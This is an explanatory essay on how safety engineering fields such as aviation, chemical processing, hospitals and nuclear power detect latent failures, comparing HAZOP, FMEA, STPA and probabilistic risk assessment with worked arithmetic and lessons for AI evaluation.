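# How other fields find hidden failures before disaster, and what AI evaluation could borrow

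## What a latent failure is, and how to judge a practice that claims to find them

A latent failure is a fault already present in a system that causes no visible harm until some condition activates it. A flat spare tyre is an example. The car drives normally, possibly for years, until another tyre bursts and the driver finds that the spare is flat. The burst is the trigger, meaning the input, event or combination of circumstances that turns a latent failure into a visible one.

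Several fields look for such faults before the trigger arrives, to avoid discovering them through a reactor accident, a bank failure, a long outage or excess patient deaths. AI evaluation, which means testing what an AI system can do and how it behaves, before or after release, faces the same kind of problem. A system may pass every test its developers thought of and still misbehave under a condition nobody tried. How much AI evaluators could borrow from other fields depends on how well the older practices work, and judging that takes a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

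### Active and latent failures

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished active from latent failures in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by front-line workers such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage lies dormant, often for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and get through the system's defences. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to produce them, far from the accident in time and place. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, the crew made the active errors, but they were also overworked and short-handed, and managers were pressing them to meet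 a tight docking schedule at Dover. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth had also left the ship trimmed nose-down.

Reason supported the argument with an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. Of the 387 root causes identified, operators had initiated only about 8%, and most lay in maintenance or in managers' decisions. The analysis covered only faults that had already surfaced in an event, so it cannot show how many others remained in the plants or whether anyone could have found them beforehand.

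Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in the body. He argued that although nobody can foresee everything that might trigger an accident, people with enough access and knowledge can assess the latent failures themselves. He conceded that the comparison would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only by looking back from a particular accident. Almost any flaw looks like a warning in hindsight, so a practice should get credit only for the failures it identifies in advance.

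Engineers apply the term to components as well as to decisions. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule on the design of large aircraft, describes latent failures as those "not detected or annunciated when they occur". A bad staffing decision, a cracked valve and a faulty line of code can all be latent failures.

### How normal operation hides a fault

The simplest reason a fault stays hidden is that nothing has triggered it yet. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) calls such a fault dormant. It describes most of the design and coding faults left in large, complex software as "elusive", because they are activated by rare combinations of internal state and incoming requests that engineers struggle to reproduce. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini,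 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. At that rate, a single user would probably never encounter a given fault, but a fleet of 5,000 machines running continuously would encounter it about once a year.

Redundancy hides faults differently. If an aircraft has two valves for one job and the backup seizes, flights still end safely as long as the other valve works. Avižienis and colleagues point out that this masking can conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of protection. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) describes layers of defence that normally divert operations away from accidents. Because the remaining layers can prevent an accident when one has failed, a good safety record is weak evidence that all of them are intact. The remedy is to inspect the parts that ordinary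 use does not exercise. If a backup fails at a constant rate of once per 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5% of the time on average; if they check it every 10,000 hours, about 5%. The FAA rule accordingly requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight, and to include the necessary maintenance tasks in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

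Sometimes the harm is already happening and nobody measures it. A payroll program that underpays some staff by a few pence produces no error message, and the underpayment continues until someone checks the sums. Running the program for longer does not reveal the fault, which is already active every month. Finding it takes a new measurement, and deciding what to measure can be hard. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system may comply with its written specification and still do something unacceptable to its users, who may recognise the failure only from its consequences. They write that failures "may require judgment to identify and characterize".

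Finally, people may record the harm but attribute it to ordinary causes, because the same harm is already common without the failure. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people of a certain age have a heart attack in a given year, and a new drug raises the figure to 11. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would expect 1 heart attack without it and 1.1 with it, and the cases it causes look like any others. Among 100,000 users, the drug adds about 100 cases to an expected 1,000. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by only about 30 either way, so someone who counts the cases and knows the background rate can detect the excess.

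### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose that testers run a system n times and nothing goes wrong. If the runs are independent and each has the same unknown probability p of failure, the chance of a wholly clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) took this "rule of three" from the statistician James Hanley and recommended it to their fellow surgeons. Surgeons at the time were publishing series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of injury to a major blood vessel. By the rule, the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in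 the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest, which correspond to about 750 and 25 patients.

By the same formula, testers need about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of encountering a one-in-a-million trigger at least once.

| Clean runs | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence | Chance of having met a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% | 0.1% |
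| 100,000 | above 0.003% | about 10% |
| 3,000,000 | above 0.0001% | 95% |

The most critical systems must be more reliable than any feasible test can show. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a program has run for some period without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge of it should expect an even chance that it will run for at least as long again. To justify a median time to failure of a billion hours on that evidence alone, the observer would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. A requirement often quoted for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, is of similar magnitude. The observer can claim higher reliability only by starting with strong beliefs about the program, and those beliefs need their own evidence.

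All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of what the system will meet in operation, and that the same product can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If a trigger is common in use but absent from the test set, 3 million clean runs put no limit on how often it causes failures. The trials must also be independent, since a thousand near-copies of one test case provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. After a repair, the count starts again from zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault, and only another long clean run would make that unlikely.

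A planner can also go wrong by entering the bound into further calculations as if it were the likely value. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate may be 0.3%, but it may also be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious figure may backfire in later predictions and decisions, and recommends stating the whole range of uncertainty, with any available prior information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds.

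### Yield, sensitivity and false positives

A well-chosen trigger is useful only if someone notices the result, so every test needs an oracle, which is whatever shows the tester that a failure has occurred, such as a crash, a broken rule or an unusually high rate of illness. An oracle can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the oracle and the surrounding test equipment could be trusted.

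Yield is the number of real, previously unknown failures that a practice finds for a given effort. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it detects, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The false positive rate matters most when real failures are rare. If 10 cases in 10,000 are dangerous, a method with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate will flag 9 of them along with about 100 harmless ones. About one in twelve flagged cases will be dangerous.

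Sensitivity determines how much a clean result should reassure us. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, use a closely related measure, testability, which is how likely a faulty program is to fail during a test. Suppose a program has an even chance of containing a serious fault, and the test gives no false alarms. If the test would expose such a fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the program has one to about 9%. If the test would expose it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 47%.

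Yield is the easiest of these measures to report but also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show how many flaws remain. A team that finds 40 flaws has done well if the system held 50, but has found only 1% of them if it held 4,000. Routine tests or the first week of use might also have revealed some of the 40, and the practice should be credited only with the rest. The number to subtract can be large because frequent faults tend to surface first. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults still in the program were those that rarely caused failures. Most early finds may therefore be faults that users would soon have met, and a later decline in finds does not mean that the system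 is free of faults.

Testers can measure what a count leaves out by using known controls, which are cases whose true answer they know in advance. If colleagues plant 50 faults and the team finds 40, its sensitivity to faults of that kind is about 80%. The share of harmless controls that the team flags as faults gives its false positive rate. The sensitivity estimate may not apply to faults that nobody has imagined, because people can't plant those.

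### Four questions for any practice

These measures are seldom all available, but we can still compare practices as different as a meeting of engineers and a database of prescriptions by asking four questions: where the triggers come from, what the oracle is, whether the tested system can respond to being tested, and how anyone learns what the practice missed.

Where a practice gets its triggers limits what it can find. In hazard analysis, experts imagine the triggers in a structured discussion. Probabilistic safety assessment uses historical records and physical models to estimate how often they will occur. Model checking uses a computer to search every state of a design, and fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Drug-safety surveillance leaves the triggers to real use, which produces combinations nobody would have thought of, but some patients are harmed before the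 failure is found.

A crash is easy for an oracle to detect and hard to dispute, so a machine can run millions of tests unattended. An unfair decision or bad advice needs a judge, who may be slow, expensive or wrong. A practice with excellent triggers and a poor oracle will cause failures without detecting them.

Unlike valves, people and organisations can change their behaviour when they know a test is coming. Before a stress test, in which supervisors estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, managers may raise more capital, or they may rearrange the balance sheet for the day of the test. The rearrangement is gaming, which means changing what a test measures without reducing the risk it is meant to assess. Staff who know the date of a red-team exercise, a mock attack by hired specialists, may be unusually alert that week. So may operators who expect a round of chaos engineering,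 the deliberate breaking of parts of a running service. In each case, behaviour during the test is no longer a sample of ordinary behaviour, so the 3/n bound does not apply to ordinary use, however large n is.

The hardest thing to learn is what a practice missed. Later accidents reveal some of it, and known controls give a partial measure. Comparing two independent searches can give another. Suppose a company's own testers find 30 flaws and outsiders seeking bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, find 20, with 10 in common. The testers caught half of what the outsiders found, so they probably caught about half of all the flaws. That puts the total near 60 and leaves about 20 that neither group has found. This estimate is likely to be too low, because searchers probably tend to miss the same flaws. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail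 on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone, and a similar reason probably applies to searchers. Often nobody keeps the necessary records. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that no one was collecting evidence on how often engineers "proved" that a program had some property and later found that it didn't.

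## Structured hazard analysis on paper: HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Before a system is built, people who know it can look for latent failures by studying the drawings and imagining what might go wrong. Left to themselves, they are likely to think first of accidents they have already heard about, so engineers have devised prompts that make a team consider less familiar possibilities. Three of the best-known methods are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Because nothing runs in any of them, the oracle is the analysts' own judgement of what would happen.

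A storage tank shows how the prompts differ. Suppose a factory keeps a flammable liquid in a tank 4 metres high. A pump draws liquid out, and an inlet pipe near the bottom refills the tank through a valve. A sensor in the base measures the pressure of the liquid above it and converts that into a level. A controller opens the valve when the reading falls to 1 metre and closes it at 3.6 metres. An overflow could cause a fire.

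### HAZOP: guide words for each pipe

HAZOP originated at Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1970s and became a standard after an explosion at a chemical plant, according to *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, 2022). *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes it as probably the most widely used way of identifying hazards in the process industry.

A leader takes a small team of specialists through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. The team states what the designers intended, such as "liquid flows from the supply line into the tank until the level reaches 3.6 metres". It then combines a guide word with a quantity such as flow, level or temperature to produce a deviation from that intention. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and which safeguards exist. If the safeguards look too weak, the team assigns someone to improve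 them.

For the tank's inlet pipe, "no flow" might mean that the valve has stuck shut, so the tank empties and the pump runs dry. "More level" might mean that the valve has stuck open. Nothing in the design would then prevent an overflow, so the team would probably ask for a separate high-level switch and a second valve. "Reverse flow" could occur if the supply pressure dropped while the valve was open, and a one-way valve would prevent it. For "other than", the team asks what would happen if the pipe delivered a different liquid. The obvious answers are a chemical reaction or a spoiled batch, and the discussion may stop there.

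### FMEA: a list of ways each part can fail

FMEA starts from the components. The analysts list every part, what it is for, how it could fail, why, and what effect the failure would have on the whole system. They then score each failure for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it would be to detect, usually from 1 to 10. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first. With invented scores, part of the worksheet for the tank might look like this:

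| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Sticks at a low reading | Overflow | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Inlet valve | Sticks open | Overflow | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Inlet valve | Sticks shut | Pump runs dry | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

Now suppose the factory switches to a liquid only 80% as dense. The pressure at any depth is a fifth lower, so the sensor reads only 80% of the true level. When the liquid reaches the brim at 4 metres, the sensor reads 3.2 metres. The controller closes the valve only when the reading reaches 3.6 metres, so the valve stays open and the tank overflows. The sensor has measured the pressure correctly, and the controller and valve have worked as designed.

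An experienced FMEA team might think of this, perhaps while discussing why a sensor could read low. But the worksheet directs attention to ways the sensor could break, and this sensor works. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that FMEA analysts in general also consider only a single cause for each effect. They can easily overlook an accident that requires two simultaneous failures. To fill that gap, engineers often draw fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it.

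### STPA: commands that could be unsafe

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA in the early 2000s for accidents like the one with the lighter liquid. Analysts first state the accident they want to prevent and the constraint that would prevent it, here that inflow must stop before the tank is full. Next they draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The diagram can include operators and managers as well as machines. For each command, the analysts then consider four possibilities:

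- nobody gives the command when the system needs it
- someone or something gives it when it is unsafe
- it comes too early, too late or out of order
- it stops too soon.

Finally, they look for ways in which each unsafe command could come about.

In the tank, the controller could cause an overflow by failing to send "close" when the tank is nearly full. The analysts ask why a working controller might fail to send it. One possible reason is that its level reading is wrong, so they look for what could cause that and find that a change in the liquid's density could. They might recommend a rule that staff recalibrate the sensor before every change of liquid, or a switch near the rim that detects the liquid directly.

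*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA on a much larger system. The agency was joining radars, command software and interceptors that separate programmes had developed, and it needed to know whether the combination had introduced new dangers. The paper illustrates the method with a fictional interceptor system. Its fire-control computer allows a launch station to fire only if an operator has declared "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track of a target. Operators choose the rules by which old tracks cease to be active. If an operator deselects all the rules, every old track remains active, and a mistaken "weapons free" entry would then allow the station to fire when there was no threat, even though no component had failed.

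Pereira and colleagues treat each unsafe command as a hypothesis, which analysts must confirm or reject by examining the system as designed and built. Without this check, a list of imagined hazards can contain many false positives. Pereira and colleagues also argue that STPA analysts know when to stop, because the analysis is complete once they have examined every command. This helps with planning, but the analysis can only be as complete as the diagram. If the tank's diagram omits the manager who orders the liquid, analysts could examine every command in it without asking who warns the control room about a new supplier.

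The paper reports that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for decisions about risk. It does not state how many hazards the analysts found in the real missile system, and the agency did not run another method for comparison. The case shows that analysts can apply STPA to a very large system, but it does not show whether an FMEA would have found fewer hazards.

### Whether separate teams find the same hazards

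Critics had often called such analyses incomplete, but Suokas (1988) argued in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that this criticism lacked a sound basis because researchers had done little to evaluate the methods scientifically. The dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* set out three ways to evaluate HAZOP: have separate analysts study the same plant, compare their findings with those from other methods, and compare them with actual accidents. Suokas and Pyy took the third approach in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank, and used them to evaluate HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods. Real incidents are good known failures to test a method against because no tester chose them for being easy to imagine, but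 an analyst who has already heard of an incident may find it too easily.

Hospital researchers later ran similar tests on FMEA, and it did badly. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust, which separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into much the same steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed markedly, so the two hospitals would have spent money on different problems.

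Each team therefore listed only about a third of the failures the other listed. If the two teams searched independently, as assumed earlier for the company testers and bounty hunters, this overlap implies a total of about 147 possible failures, 64 of which neither team listed. Shared blind spots would again make this estimate too low, but it could be too high if the teams sometimes described the same failure in different words.

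The researchers also compared the lists with the trust's database of reported incidents. Of 22 relevant reports from the three years to January 2009, 13 were of types the teams had listed, a sensitivity of 59%. With so few reports, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The researchers recruited the teams in 2009, so searching the trust's own records first would have revealed the gap. When Shebl and colleagues asked other staff to review the results, only three consultants replied, and one pointed out that the teams had overlooked allergy checks and the recording of patients' age and weight.

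These lists take a lot of staff time to produce. *A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises hospitals to allow 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first analysis of a narrowly defined process. For a team of seven, that is 70 to 105 person-hours.

HAZOP teams may agree more closely. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that audits HAZOPs, gives its own account of one comparison, in which two teams each missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. It also says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other times when a plant is not running continuously, and that this omission has led to serious accidents. If two teams both skip start-up, they will agree with each other and miss the same hazards.

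*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification* (2025) examined how fully HAZOP teams had recorded the protective equipment already in place, including pressure relief valves. The completeness of these records varied significantly with the experience of the facilitator who ran the meetings, and tended to improve when teams later revisited a study.

### Whether STPA finds more

Leveson has claimed in a slide presentation that the approach behind STPA is more powerful than traditional analysis and "orders of magnitude less expensive". Several published comparisons support the claim about power. In one, analysts using STPA on a Japanese cargo spacecraft found all the causes in the original fault trees, and others. In another, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, analysts identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. However, Sulaman and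 colleagues, who review this work, note that the people who compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had created it or helped to develop it. An analyst who knows the older analysis and hopes to improve on it will probably find something to add, whatever the method.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran a fairer comparison in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, although their research group included a developer of STPA software. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The groups listed software safety requirements, meaning things the software must do or avoid for the system to be safe. The experimenters then calculated what share of the combined list each method had produced.

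| Method | Average share of all listed requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |

The students listed about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23% longer, so per minute the advantage was only about 10%. Each average comes from only three group lists, written by people with little experience of safety analysis. The shares also don't measure what fraction of real failures each method detected, because the combined list contained whatever the students had written. A method that encouraged implausible requirements would have scored well, and a hazard that every group overlooked would not have lowered any method's score.

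Sulaman and colleagues used experienced analysts instead. One of them applied STPA to a car's forward collision-avoidance system, and another, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA to the same system. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21. Some of the STPA hazards were broader, so 13 on the FMEA list corresponded to 11 on the STPA list. That left 8 hazards that only the FMEA analyst had found and 11 that only the STPA analyst had. (The paper's text gives 9, but its own item-by-item matching gives 11.)

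Two of the 11 involved interactions between components and none of the 8 did, as STPA's supporters would predict. But the FMEA analyst found many software hazards, which critics of FMEA had said the method could not reveal. Neither analyst identified any hazard from human error, perhaps because the system needed little human input. The STPA analyst gave more detailed causes, which the authors attributed to the prompts about missing and unsafe commands. They concluded that the methods complement each other.

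Even this result is hard to attribute to the methods. The two hospital teams both used FMEA and still missed about two-thirds of each other's findings, so the FMEA analyst and the STPA analyst, who missed between a third and a half of each other's, may have differed only because they were different people. Telling whether the methods or the analysts made the difference would take several independent teams per method, and confirming that the extra hazards were real would require checking them against the built system or its later accidents. A more recent paper, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, also favors STPA, though over functional hazard analysis rather than FMEA. Functional hazard analysis starts from what each part of a system is supposed to do. Overall, the evidence gives some reason to expect that STPA will prompt analysts to consider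 interactions they might otherwise overlook. It gives much less reason to drop FMEA, since an STPA analyst working alone would have missed 8 of the hazards in the car.

### The arithmetic of risk priority numbers

An FMEA team must decide which of the failures it lists to fix first, and the risk priority number is a poor guide. The number is a product of ordinal scores, which rank failures without showing how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues argue that multiplying such scores is therefore invalid.

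On the hospital teams' scale, an occurrence score of 8 meant about once a month and a score of 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 was therefore eight or nine times as frequent as one scored 8, but its risk priority number was only an eighth higher if the other scores were the same. Uneven steps like this can reverse a ranking. In the tank worksheet, the stuck sensor scores 112 and the valve that sticks open scores 96, so the team would deal with the sensor first. If an occurrence score of 3 meant eight times as often as a score of 2, the valve should come first by a wide margin.

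Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an engineering critique by Bowles, list further oddities. Multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products. Some, such as 60, 72 and 120, can each arise from 24 combinations of scores, which may represent very different risks. A small disagreement about one score also changes the product more when the other two scores are high. With severity listed first, failures scored 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 both come to 192, but adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second only to 216.

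A low product can also hide a severe failure. In the car study, the analyst rated an attacker impersonating a measuring device 5 out of 5 for severity but thought an attack very unlikely, so the risk priority number was only 15 out of a possible 125. Sulaman and colleagues themselves call such values misleading.

One defence is that teams need only a rough order to start a discussion. The FMEA analyst in the car study said interpreting the number qualitatively gave him confidence in it. A rough order is reasonable if the team also reviews every severe failure regardless of its total, but it does not justify ignoring everything below a cut-off. Teams could also design scales on which each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed amount, and add the scores instead of multiplying them. A more thorough remedy is to replace the occurrence score with a failure rate, as in the probabilistic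 version of FMEA that Sulaman and colleagues describe, and compare it with the highest rate the designers would tolerate. Engineers can legitimately multiply rates if they have them. A manufacturer may know how often its valves stick, but probably nobody has counted how often a factory changes the liquid in a tank without telling the control room.

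## Estimating the risk of rare external events at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers multiply rates instead of scores, even for disasters their own plant has never experienced. Their method, probabilistic safety assessment (American engineers usually call it probabilistic risk assessment), estimates how often a plant will suffer damage to its reactor core, which contains the fuel. Earthquakes and floods make the estimate difficult because severe ones are so rare that analysts have few records, and because a single one can disable several safety systems and their backups at once.

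### From a hazard curve to a core-damage frequency

For earthquakes, analysts start with a hazard curve, which shows how many times a year, on average, shaking at the site will exceed a given strength. Seismologists derive the curve from records of past earthquakes and models of nearby faults. Engineers then estimate each component's fragility, which is the probability that it will fail at a given strength of shaking. A tank might have a 1% chance of failing in moderate shaking and a 60% chance in violent shaking.

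Analysts combine these estimates in an event tree, which starts with the earthquake and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree supplies the probability for each branch. For a backup diesel generator, it would include failures of the engine, the battery, the control panel and the surrounding building. Suppose very strong shaking has a 50% chance of cutting the plant off from the electricity grid. The diesel generators should then start, but there is a 20% chance that they all fail. Operators can still cool the core with a steam-driven pump, but there is a 50% chance that they don't start it in time. The probability of core damage from such shaking is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%.

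The 20% is easy to get wrong. If the plant has two generators, they are probably of the same make and stand on the same floor, so an earthquake that breaks one will often break the other. An analyst who gave each a 20% chance of failing and treated the failures as independent would put the chance of losing both at only 4%, and the chance of core damage at 1%.

Finally, analysts divide the hazard curve into bands of shaking, multiply the frequency of each band by the probability of core damage in it, and add the results. Here is an example with three bands and invented numbers:

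| Shaking | Frequency | Probability of core damage | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | once in 1,000 years | 0.001 | 1 |
| Very strong | once in 10,000 years | 0.05 | 5 |
| Extreme | once in 100,000 years | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total | | | 11 |

The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or 11 per million years. If extreme shaking occurs ten times as often as the seismologists estimated, the total rises to 56 per million years, about five times the first estimate. The same error in the frequency of strong shaking would raise the total only to 20. A tenfold error in the middle band would also raise it to 56, but an error that large is most likely for extreme shaking, because instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century. The total therefore depends heavily on the estimated frequency of extreme shaking, which has the least evidence behind it.

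Operating experience cannot settle how rare core damage is. By the rule of three, a fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 3,000 years without core damage to show that it occurs fewer than 10 times per million reactor-years.

### What American operators found

In 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of all American nuclear plants to look for weaknesses that an earthquake, fire, flood, storm or nearby accident could turn into a severe accident. The NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002) summarises the 70 submissions, which covered every operating reactor.

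About 40% of the seismic studies were probabilistic assessments. In the largest group of these, the estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes was between 10 and 100 times per million years. The rest were seismic margin assessments, in which engineers chose one earthquake, usually stronger than the plant was designed to survive, and worked out which parts might fail, much as a bank stress test examines one imagined recession. This method doesn't require estimating how often the earthquake will occur.

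Almost every operator reported finding no seismic vulnerability, yet 70% of the plants proposed seismic improvements, and 84% of those plants proposed changes to hardware. The contradiction arose partly because the NRC had never defined "vulnerability". Some operators used a threshold for core-damage frequency, some said they had no vulnerabilities without explaining what would count as one, and others avoided the word. One operator might call poorly anchored equipment a vulnerability, while another might call the same kind of equipment an "outlier" or "anomaly". At Quad Cities in Illinois, the operator first reported fire vulnerabilities. It then repeated the analysis, giving more credit to existing equipment, actions by plant staff and some repairs it had made in response, and concluded that the vulnerabilities did not exist.

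We can learn more from the repairs than from the verdicts. Many of the repairs came from walking round the plant, where trained teams inspected the equipment, checked its anchorage and looked for anything nearby that could fall on it or hit it. These repairs included replacing missing bolts, restraining gas cylinders and ladders, and fastening together electrical cabinets that could bang into each other. Some plants had to strengthen block walls that might have collapsed onto safety equipment.

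These walkdowns probably found so much because they examined the plant as it stood. A drawing of a generator doesn't show the gas cylinder someone left beside it last month. Drawings also tend to show one system at a time, but a collapsing wall can damage anything next to it. And an inspector can see that a missing bolt is worth replacing without knowing how often earthquakes occur, so errors in the hazard curve hardly affect the finding. At sites with little seismic hazard, the NRC considered the walkdowns the most significant product of the exercise.

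The number of repairs is only a rough measure of yield. Nobody knows how many of these faults would have caused a failure in a real earthquake, or how many others the teams missed. The count also leaves out faults found earlier. Of the 20 seismic studies that reported no improvements, about half were for plants where faults had already been found and fixed under a previous programme. Conversely, some operators proposed repairs without firmly committing to them, yet the published core-damage frequencies were calculated as if every proposed repair had been completed.

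The examination had large gaps. It considered reactors only at full power and excluded sabotage and terrorism. The NRC's reviewers assessed whether each operator's process could find vulnerabilities, but they did not try to validate the results, and they visited only four plants during follow-up reviews.

The risk estimates also depended on some weak inputs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which supplied many of the hazard curves, published one set in 1989 and a generally lower set in 1994. Some analysts accounted for an earthquake's effect on operators by multiplying the usual rate of human error by 5 or 10 for medium shaking and assuming that operators would always fail in the strongest shaking. Neither choice had a strong technical basis. Some also replaced all the components they considered sturdy with a single imaginary "surrogate". If the surrogate was a leading cause of core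 damage, they could not tell which real component was responsible. When the NRC reviewed a sample of fragility calculations, their quality seemed to depend on the analyst's experience, just as the completeness of HAZOP records depended on the facilitator's.

### Floods and small differences in height

Most operators did far fewer calculations for floods. According to the NRC's *High Winds, Floods, and Other External Events*, a chapter of the same report, operators assessed floods qualitatively in 58 of the 70 submissions, typically by showing that the plant met the regulator's 1975 review criteria and inspecting it for later changes. In the other 12, they used probabilistic assessment and estimated the frequency of core damage from floods at about 0.02 to 7 per million years. No operator declared a flood vulnerability, but together they listed 32 improvements they had made or were considering,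 17 of them to hardware. Some were simple, such as weather stripping on doors. Walkdowns had revealed doors that were not watertight and two conduits through which water could enter critical buildings.

Flood damage has a sharper threshold than earthquake damage. Water does no harm just below a doorsill but can ruin everything in the room once it rises slightly higher. In a few submissions, the NRC found that changing the critical flood level by perhaps a few inches would have raised the predicted frequency too much for the operator to dismiss the hazard. One operator counted on sandbags stacked up to 9 feet high. Several relied on barriers made of materials like logs or concrete beams, without saying whether anyone had tested them. But many operators had cautiously assumed that the highest waves would coincide with the highest water, and the NRC expected most floods to rise slowly enough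 for staff to respond.

High waves and high water coincided in December 1999, when a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes of the Blayais nuclear plant in south-western France. The plant's designers had allowed for tides and storm surges, but not adequately for wind-driven waves on top of them. Water spread through underground passages and disabled equipment in several safety systems at once, including safety pumps in two of the four reactors. The operators kept the reactors cool, and the fuel was undamaged.

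### Fukushima: what analysts had and had not foreseen

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off external power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. About 46 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site, where the ground was 10 metres above sea level, with water reaching about 14 metres above sea level. It submerged the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors, and all but one of the emergency diesel generators stopped supplying power. Three reactors suffered severe core damage.

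Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had designed for a tsunami of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, using a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published in 2002. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) acknowledges that the older method took the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark, with some allowance for uncertainty. The method gave a design height without estimating how often a higher wave might arrive. In 2008 TEPCO made a trial calculation for an earthquake off Fukushima like the one that devastated the Sanriku coast, farther north, in 1896. The calculated tsunami was more than 15 metres high at the site. TEPCO asked the JSCE to study the question further, and had not raised the plant's defences by 2011.

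Meanwhile, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a government body, had been developing scenarios since 2004 for how a tsunami could cause an accident at a nuclear plant. *Usability of Tsunami PRA Based on Accidents of Fukushima Dai-ichi NPP* (Ebisawa, Sugino and colleagues, 2012) describes these scenarios. In one event tree, a tsunami disables the seawater pumps, the power supply and the emergency generators. Steam-driven systems cool the core for a while, but the core is damaged if nobody restores the pumps. Five of the six failures on JNES's list occurred at Fukushima, and investigators had not confirmed whether the sixth, flooding of the reactor buildings, had occurred.

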